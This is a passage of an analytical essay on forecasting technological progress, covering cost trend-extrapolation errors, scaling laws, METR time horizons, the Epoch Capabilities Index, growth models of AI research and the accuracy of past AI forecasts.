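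A forecast *τ* years ahead has two sources of error. One is the *τ* shocks still to come. If each has variance *K*², together they have variance *τK*². The other is the estimate of *μ*. An average of *m* past yearly changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and extending it over *τ* years multiplies the error by *τ* and the variance by *τ*². The expected squared error is the sum,

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With ten yearly changes on record, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 7.5 for a forecast five years ahead and 20 for one ten years ahead, so doubling the horizon multiplies the squared error by about 2.7. Forecasters must also estimate *K* from the same short record, so Farmer and Lafond multiply by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which raises the two figures to 9.6 and 25.7. The table gives the squared error with this factor, in units of the estimated *K*².

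| Yearly changes on record, *m* | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 25.7 |
| 40 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice what the formula implied. This is probably because shocks tend to persist, so a good year often follows another good year. When they added a single measure of persistence for all technologies, the formula matched the errors well. But they chose its value to fit those same errors, and the records of individual technologies suggested much weaker persistence.

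Their most useful result on whether relations change is that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, at about the rate expected if nothing had shifted. If the rate of improvement had shifted often, old data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have been more accurate. The records do contain structural breaks, but these were not so large or common that they made old data worthless.

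The method gives a testable forecast for solar panels. Their price fell by about 10% a year from 1980, reaching $0.82 per watt in 2013, and *K* was 0.15. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a price of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 money. After allowing for persistent shocks, the typical error in the logarithm of the price is about 1.03, which corresponds to a range of roughly 5 to 42 cents. There is about a 5% chance that the error would reach 1.7, the amount needed for the price not to fall at all.

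Fast-improving technologies are also less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. With *m* = 10, the typical ten-year error is then a factor of about 1.6 for a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year, and about 7.6 at a rate of 0.5, close to the transistor's. But the faster technology also takes less time to improve by a given factor, so the typical error in predicting when the cost will reach a given level is between four and five years for both, or somewhat more with persistent shocks. A forecaster may therefore be able to date a milestone about as well for a fast-moving technology as for a slow one, even though its level in ten years is much harder to predict.

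### Experts and trend lines

Experts know about designs that have not yet reached the market, so they might be expected to forecast costs better than extrapolating past prices would. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took ranges that experts had given in earlier surveys and ranges from versions of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted to the data available at the time, and compared both with the costs in 2019.

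The trend lines' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the trend lines' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges also tended to be narrower, which suggests overconfidence. Knowing what was in the laboratories evidently did not help the experts much in predicting the pace.

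But both methods underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues suspect a structural change across the energy sector, as governments and markets began to favour clean technologies. If so, the trend lines missed a break of the kind that makes economists' equations fail, though this one sped up progress. Because the same policies affected all six technologies, neither the methods' errors nor their wins over the experts count as six independent results. No forecast covered more than ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

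Forecasters have been slow to correct this pessimism. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 long-term scenarios that found projections still overestimated the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them to describe a technology rather than predict how fast it will improve. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. They then looked up how fast the costs of similar technologies had fallen. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with the real costs by 83–100%. Three technologies are a small test, but it is sensible to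 estimate the pace from the record of other technologies and ask experts only about what exists.

A larger recent test forecast the adoption of technologies rather than their cost. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) collected 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and used a curve that rises quickly and then levels off to forecast each one's growth from data up to some point in its past. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and from a point when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. It is hard to tell early on where the curve will level off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard methods still tend to underestimate the ceiling when 30% of the curve is visible.

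Forecasters who ignore the ceiling can make the opposite mistake. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. Solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its total energy, so this forecast will be far too high. They had presented it as a rough extrapolation without error estimates and warned that production deviates from exponential growth more than cost does.

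### Technologies that failed and trends that broke

The technologies in these tests may have been unusually predictable. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and production, measured in the same unit throughout. This excluded any product that manufacturers abandoned after six years. Wagenvoort's 120 technologies had all completed their growth. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

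Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full record. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by a factor of two or three in the United States and, they say, has tended to rise elsewhere too. A forecaster may reasonably restrict a method to technologies that have improved so far. But using the full record also removes some that improved at first and then stopped, which nobody could have known in advance, so the method looks better than it would have been in use.

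The damage is probably limited. The method does not assume that every cost falls. For a cost like coal's, which has fluctuated without a trend for 150 years, it estimates a drift near zero. Farmer and Lafond also repeated their test on random halves of the 53 technologies, and the errors grew in the same way, so the result does not depend on a handful of technologies. The test cannot show what the missing ones would have done.

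Trends sometimes break, as the one in DNA sequencing costs did. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $7 million in October 2007, a fall of roughly 35% a year. Then laboratories switched to a new kind of machine that reads millions of fragments at once. A year later the cost was about $340,000, compared with more than $4 million on the old trend. At the earlier rate, that one-year drop would have taken six or seven years. This sudden drop is also why sequencing has by far the largest *K* among Farmer and Lafond's improving technologies.

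Other trends end because they reach a limit. The clock speed of computer processors rose for decades, then levelled off around 2004 because faster chips would have overheated. The number of components per chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra components to put several processors on each chip. Extending both trends from 2000 would have given the right forecast for components and the wrong one for clock speed, although the two trends looked equally dependable at the time.

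Sometimes a forecaster can predict a slowdown by splitting a cost into parts. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2025), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so they expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They found no such floor for solar power, where both parts have fallen by about 12% a year.

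Even Wright's *w* changes over time. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, compared early, experimental phases with the rapid growth that followed. Costs fell more per doubling in the later phase in 35 of 49 cases, but more per year in only 25 of 51. Because *r* = *wg*, slower growth in production can cancel faster learning.

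### Cost and ability

Nearly all of this evidence is about cost, which is easier to predict than what a technology can do. A kilowatt-hour is the same today as it was in 1980. Farmer and Lafond call finding such constant units a ubiquitous problem, and admit that some of their own series lack them. Their television prices, for example, ignore how much better televisions became. There is no agreed unit for the ability to write a legal brief or run an experiment.

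The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because many of these costs also measure performance, as dollars per transistor does when inverted to transistors per dollar. Some abilities can also be measured on a stable scale. For example, chess programs gained rating points at a fairly regular rate as computers became more powerful, even though programmers changed their methods.

A more lasting difficulty is that a forecast of the rate of improvement does not show what the improvement will make possible. In 1975 an engineer could have predicted the price of a transistor in 1995 reasonably well, but could not have derived the World Wide Web from it. OpenAI's chief scientist was in a similar position in 2026, when he expected a given level of pretraining loss to bring transformative capabilities but could not name them. Popper's argument still applies, since predicting new uses of a technology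 often means inventing them first. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI, such as when it will cause mass unemployment or be able to design a weapon, depend on both the rate of improvement and what the improvement makes possible.

### Trends that outlast their techniques

For about half a century, the number of components on a chip doubled at a similar pace, even as chip makers replaced the materials, the shape of the transistor and the light they use to print circuits, some of them several times. Nobody in 1965 could have described the later techniques. Using Moore's law as a target may have helped the industry, but many of the chemicals in these databases improved steadily without such a target.

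A trend that continues through several changes of technique must depend on something steadier than any one of them, perhaps steady demand, growing budgets, or many engineers who look for a replacement when the old method reaches its limits. Such a trend has more autonomy than a relation that holds for one design. But it has lasted through only the changes that happened to occur, and we can mostly only guess at the conditions behind it. Its rate also need not be constant. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which the rate of improvement in computing rose over long periods, so a constant rate is a fair approximation for perhaps fifty years.

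Forecasters can still learn something from such trends. By pooling dozens of technologies, they have found out how wrong a trend line usually is, which remains useful to know when one of the trends breaks. In the table, extending the record from 10 yearly changes to 40 cuts the squared error of a ten-year forecast from 25.7 to 13.2. But no record, however long, brings the error below 10, because the future shocks remain. To do better, forecasters would have to predict the shocks themselves. Farmer and Lafond think that data on production, research spending and patents could help with this. Some shocks, such as a change in the price of raw materials, involve no discovery. But where the shock is an invention, like the new sequencing machines, Popper's second premise is an obstacle to predicting it.

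## Proposed laws of AI progress and whether they survive new methods

For decades, engineers could track progress in chips by counting the components on each one, whatever technique they used to make it. Anyone looking for a similar regularity in AI first has to decide what to measure. Some proposed laws describe how well a model predicts text, others describe the length of the tasks it can complete or its scores on many tests, and a few describe the research that produces new models. If one of these laws still held after a major change of method, AI forecasters would have something close to the meteorologists' fixed *F*.

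### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, to the resources that went into the training. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is not perfectly predictable. *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from too small a model, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from too little text. The exponents *α* and *β* determine how fast these two losses shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

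Chinchilla, the team's main model, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, its loss should be

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

These constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the fit from data in the original paper's plots. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the team had rounded the constants too much in the paper. The original error ranges were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. The table compares the two sets of constants.

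| | Published in 2022 | Corrected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| *E*, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* and *α* | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482 and 0.348 |
| *B* and *β* | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the parameters and text | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, for Chinchilla's computing power | 93 | 18 |

The published and corrected constants nearly agree about Chinchilla itself and differ more about larger models. They differ most on how a company should divide a fixed amount of computing between model size and text. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a larger model leaves less computing for text. Under the published constants, the best model would be less than half Chinchilla's size and trained on twice as much text. The corrected constants lead to almost exactly what DeepMind built, at 20 tokens per parameter,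 and they agree with two other methods in the original paper.

Other doubts about the formula mattered less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three ways to read the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, but the main conclusions held under each. Fitting the constants still involves some judgement. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer starts from each of 4,500 combinations of guesses and keeps the result with the lowest error. Its subtitle refers to the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different formulas fit the same data about equally well.

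Scaling laws have produced some impressive forecasts for models built in the same way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. But the constants in a scaling law are specific to a particular network design, training procedure and collection of text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that most extra computing should go to larger models, whereas DeepMind's implied that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. The two teams had counted parameters and set up their training runs differently. The constants are most like a weather model's fitted coefficient for heat passing from sea to air, but they have no law like energy conservation behind them.

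### From loss to ability

The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do, which is what most people want to know. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Loss is also an average over all the text, most of which has little to do with any given task.

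In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published attempts to predict a larger model's performance on specific tasks from the performance of smaller models. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the pattern completely.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures for leading models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity, its measure of loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody could have predicted that result from the earlier figures. The next table shows the figures in Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

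| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss alone does not determine ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models. It beats GPT-4o but falls behind o1 and o3, which went through much more reinforcement learning. Similarly, on a smaller scale, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

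Pachocki nevertheless considers loss the key measure, because in his view the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Lorica points out that loss has also remained useful as a measure while many tests became obsolete. But it doesn't provide a common scale, because each company measures loss on its own code and outsiders can compare only the slopes. Larsen and colleagues also note that nobody knows how low loss can go.

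### Task time horizons

METR measures ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to an AI system and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. A simple version is

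*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If *H* is two hours and *k* is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes difficulty. The system itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

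The proposed law is that *H* doubles at regular intervals:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

where *t* is now the time since some starting date, *H*₀ the horizon on that date and *T* the doubling time. The only input is the calendar. METR's staff compared this exponential with a straight line and with a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date, and it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either.

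Even a forecaster who fully trusts the exponential has to choose which years to use, and the doubling time depends on that choice. A January update from METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18, 35 or 86 hours in a year.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. In the same update, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. METR rescored only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Unlike weather centres, AI forecasters therefore cannot always retest the past.

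Long tasks make time horizons increasingly hard to measure. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

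*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's time horizon plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a research direction well. METR had already found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

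### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI are useful only for a short time, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join old and new tests into one scale. They assume that model *m* gets the following score on test *b*:

score = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)), with *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the test's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With *α*_b = 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. Scores from models that took both an easy test and a hard one make it possible to compare the difficulty of the two tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

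The equation includes neither the date nor computing power, yet the best models' capability rose at a fairly constant rate. The research group Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month, beating the previous record of 169 held by GPT-6 Astra. The trend line Epoch AI had fitted to record-setting models up to June gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The new score was about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the top of that range. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a week later, so the jump was not limited to one company. Two models released within days of each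 other are too few to tell whether the slope has changed or progress has made a one-time jump.

The main weakness of the index is that it reduces ability to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The tests also lean towards mathematics and other problems with clear answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Fitting a better line to the index would not fix this, because the unit it uses is only loosely related to useful work.

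### Reasoning models and the change of slope

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For forecasting purposes this was a paradigm change, because developers could now use extra computing to improve ability in a new way. It is therefore a good test of the proposed laws' autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, meaning how well they continue to hold when methods change.

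| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.904 for GPT-4o | 0.902 for o3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | About 6 points a year | About 14 points a year |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months, 2019–2025 | Doubling every 3 months since the start of 2024 |
| WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code | One straight line | The same line |

The loss barely changed, so a scaling law for it would have held, but the relationship between loss and ability would not have. The trends in ability kept their form but changed slope. Extending the index's old line would have predicted a best score of about 145 in August 2026, when the actual best was 162. Starting instead from the best score in August 2025, 150, and adding the old gain of 6 points a year would have predicted 156. Restarting from the latest value would therefore have removed about two-thirds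 of the error, and the same method works for economists.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted eight types of curve to each of four measures of ability, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

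The fourth measure, WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no break. This may be because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The three measures that did show faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The acceleration may therefore be much weaker elsewhere. The three also overlap in subject matter, so they are not independent confirmations.

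The dates do not quite fit the explanation either. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the index's change of slope in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and the change in METR's measure in October. Ho and colleagues also found April, with progress nearly twice as fast afterwards. With so few record-setting models a year, an estimate of the date could easily be off by several months. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning in general around then, and may have been speeding up before anyone sold a model described as a reasoning model. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data without any acceleration, on average it still reported one 38% of the time, so I would not put much weight on April by itself.

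Some curves that bend upwards smoothly also did well in Epoch AI's comparison, and the data were not enough to choose between these curves and two straight lines. The choice affects forecasts, because two straight lines suggest that progress will continue at 14 points a year until the next big change of method, whereas a smooth curve means that it will keep speeding up without one.

### Better algorithms

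Reasoning was only one improvement among many. To separate better methods from greater computing power, Ho and colleagues use the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* the number of operations in its training, *k* the gain from more computing and *b* the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

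e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year on this capability scale, so on these figures better algorithms account for slightly more than half of the progress. The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. One LLaMA family implies a yearly factor of about 4 and another about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's real figures, gives algorithms a larger role. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, he writes, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. Public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders think a model used three times as much computing as it did, the equation above understates the contribution of its algorithms by 0.168 × log 3, or about 0.18 units.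 That is more than seven months of algorithmic progress at the average rate. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

This weakens a law based on computing power alone. Companies order chips years ahead, so forecasters can predict *F* reasonably well. But predicting *b* means predicting the results of research, to which Popper's objection applies. A new idea can also alter *k*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves only 10% of the computing in a small training run and 75% in one 100,000 times as large. Ho and colleagues lack the data to measure such differences, so they assume there are none.

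According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that change came from new algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Either way, a forecaster who had fitted *L* against time would have needed a new line. The break came well after the switch to reasoning models, which had barely affected the loss.

### Growth models of AI research

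A growth model tries to predict algorithmic progress instead of extrapolating it. The best-known ones are the AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, and GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025. Both build on an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge. In a simplified form,

(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *a* × *L*^*λ* × *K*^(1−*λ*) × *S*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability a given amount of computing produces. *L* now stands for research labour and *K* for the computing power available for experiments. *λ* is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and *a* is a constant. The last factor represents how each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and *β* measures how much harder.

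Once AI does the research, research labour grows with *S* itself, so if *K* stays fixed, the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*λ*−*β*). If *λ* is 0.55, ten doublings of *S* would double the growth rate with a *β* of 0.45 and halve it with a *β* of 0.65. A difference of 0.2 in *β* can therefore separate explosive growth from a slowdown, and no measurement of *β* is anywhere near that precise.

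| Quantity | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Computing for experiments, *K* | Known to companies, estimated by outsiders |
| Past growth of *S* | Estimated, with the wide range that Ho and colleagues found |
| Difficulty of new ideas, *β* | Inferred from the uncertain history of *S* and of research effort |
| Weight of labour, *λ* | Mostly judged |
| How much AI multiplies research labour | Surveys, company data and judgement |
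| Ability or computing needed to automate research or all work | Judged, since nobody has reached that point |

The AI Futures Model also requires an assumption about the time horizon a system needs before it can replace human programmers, and GATE requires one about how much computing, adjusted for better algorithms, would automate every task in the economy. Users can change these settings, which makes the assumptions open, but the headline date still depends heavily on numbers someone chose. One of METR's researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February (METR, 2026). A simpler model makes the assumed values easier to see, but they are still based on judgment.

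A dispute about Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with real data. In November 2026, METR found that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to buy more computing for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that AI's share falls below 50% when this added computing is counted separately.

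Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Progress doubles if labour alone grows 3.5-fold (3.5^0.55 is about 2) or if labour and computing both double. The two cases show the same past progress but imply different futures, because a limit on computing would hardly have slowed the first but would have removed nearly half of the acceleration in the second. Any forecast from the equation depends on the exact exponents, although Tadepalli's general conclusion does not.

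Growth models should, in principle, handle new methods better than a trend line does. They can represent reasoning models as a rise in *S*, just as a weather model can take a higher carbon dioxide level as an input. But the weather model's response comes from tested physics, while *λ* and *β* summarise how research happened to work in the past. If AI systems run experiments differently from people, both may change during the very period people most want to forecast. Davidson thinks one such problem, that some algorithms help only in large training runs, matters little in practice, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

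### Theory, reference classes and the brain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this work. In a 2024 essay on the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, they argued that a forecaster can justify such a number with either a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, or a well-tested theory of how the event would happen. Insurers use a reference class to price the risk of a car accident. Narayanan and Kapoor found neither justification for human extinction through AI, and concluded that the published probabilities were too unreliable to guide policy. In another essay that year, they argued that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, but that the new abilities people care about follow no known law.

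Their objection is very strong for extinction but weaker for the index or the time horizon, which have at least a few years of data. The cost records of dozens of technologies also give a rough idea of how far trend lines usually miss. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. Ho and colleagues are comfortable extrapolating, and even a forecast they deliberately started at the worst possible moment, September 2024, was only slightly too low over the following year. But they call their extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. On the second point, the evidence since 2024 has mostly favoured the critics, because reasoning models gained so much ability with practically no change in loss. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

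Erdil shares the distrust of extrapolation but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that past trends are fine for predicting how fast AI will improve at things it can already do a little, but useless for things it cannot do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, question answering or image generation. Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu based the estimate on tasks that language models could already help with and assumed, in effect, that later systems would only do those tasks more cheaply.

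Erdil's argument about new abilities starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computing is enough. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system to do anything a person can learn. AI companies passed that amount around 2023. They also have enough data for most tasks, so what they still lack is the learning algorithm.

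Erdil then estimates how much computing it might take to find that algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that it used at most 10^45 operations. People had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI by 2025, and Erdil expected that total to grow a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between the 2025 total and 10^45, the chance of reaching it by 2030 is between 3 in 19 and 3 in 15, or about 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the argument, but adds that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

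This argument is closer to a theory than a trend line is, and a change of training method would not overturn it, since it assumes nothing about how the algorithm works. But the answer depends mostly on the width of the range. The upper end is a physical limit rather than an estimate of what the search will take. If it were lowered from 10^45 to 10^36, which no known fact about evolution rules out, the same three factors of ten would give a chance of 30–50%.

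## Whether forecasts of AI progress have become more accurate

Nobody can check Erdil's estimate until 2030. But people have made many forecasts of AI progress with shorter deadlines, such as predictions of the best score on a particular test a year later, and a good number of those deadlines have passed.

### What improvement would look like

Meteorologists know that they have improved because they have scored forecasts at the same range every year for decades. The equivalent for AI would be a forecast made one year ahead, every year, about the same kind of result. Its skill, measured against a naive forecast for the same year, would be

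skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the naive forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the naive one scores 0. The easiest naive forecast to beat assumes that nothing will change. One that continues the recent trend is harder to beat.

Nobody seems to have kept a comparable record of forecast accuracy for AI. The forecasting contests so far have differed in their questions and participants, and few have run more than twice. Their results still allow a rough comparison between early and recent forecasts.

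### Test scores a year ahead

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters compete for prizes. The contestants predicted the best AI scores on four tests as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best-known tests were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

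*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. They had considered each of these results very unlikely. Scores on a video test also rose somewhat faster than expected, but systems improved more slowly than expected at recognising images altered to fool them.

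The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on the day of the deadline. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the forecast of 12.7%, which would have been too high. One deadline on one test is therefore a poor measure of anyone's skill. But Steinhardt had also paid the group Samotsvety for a longer-range forecast, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% even by 2026.

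Some forecasters did much better in the second round. The 2023 results fell near the middle of the range Steinhardt predicted in July 2022, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasts on the website Metaculus were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated the MMLU result.

The best recent comparison is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results. The last column of the table applies the skill formula, with "no change" as the naive forecast.

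| Test | Score at the start | Forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 0.13 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
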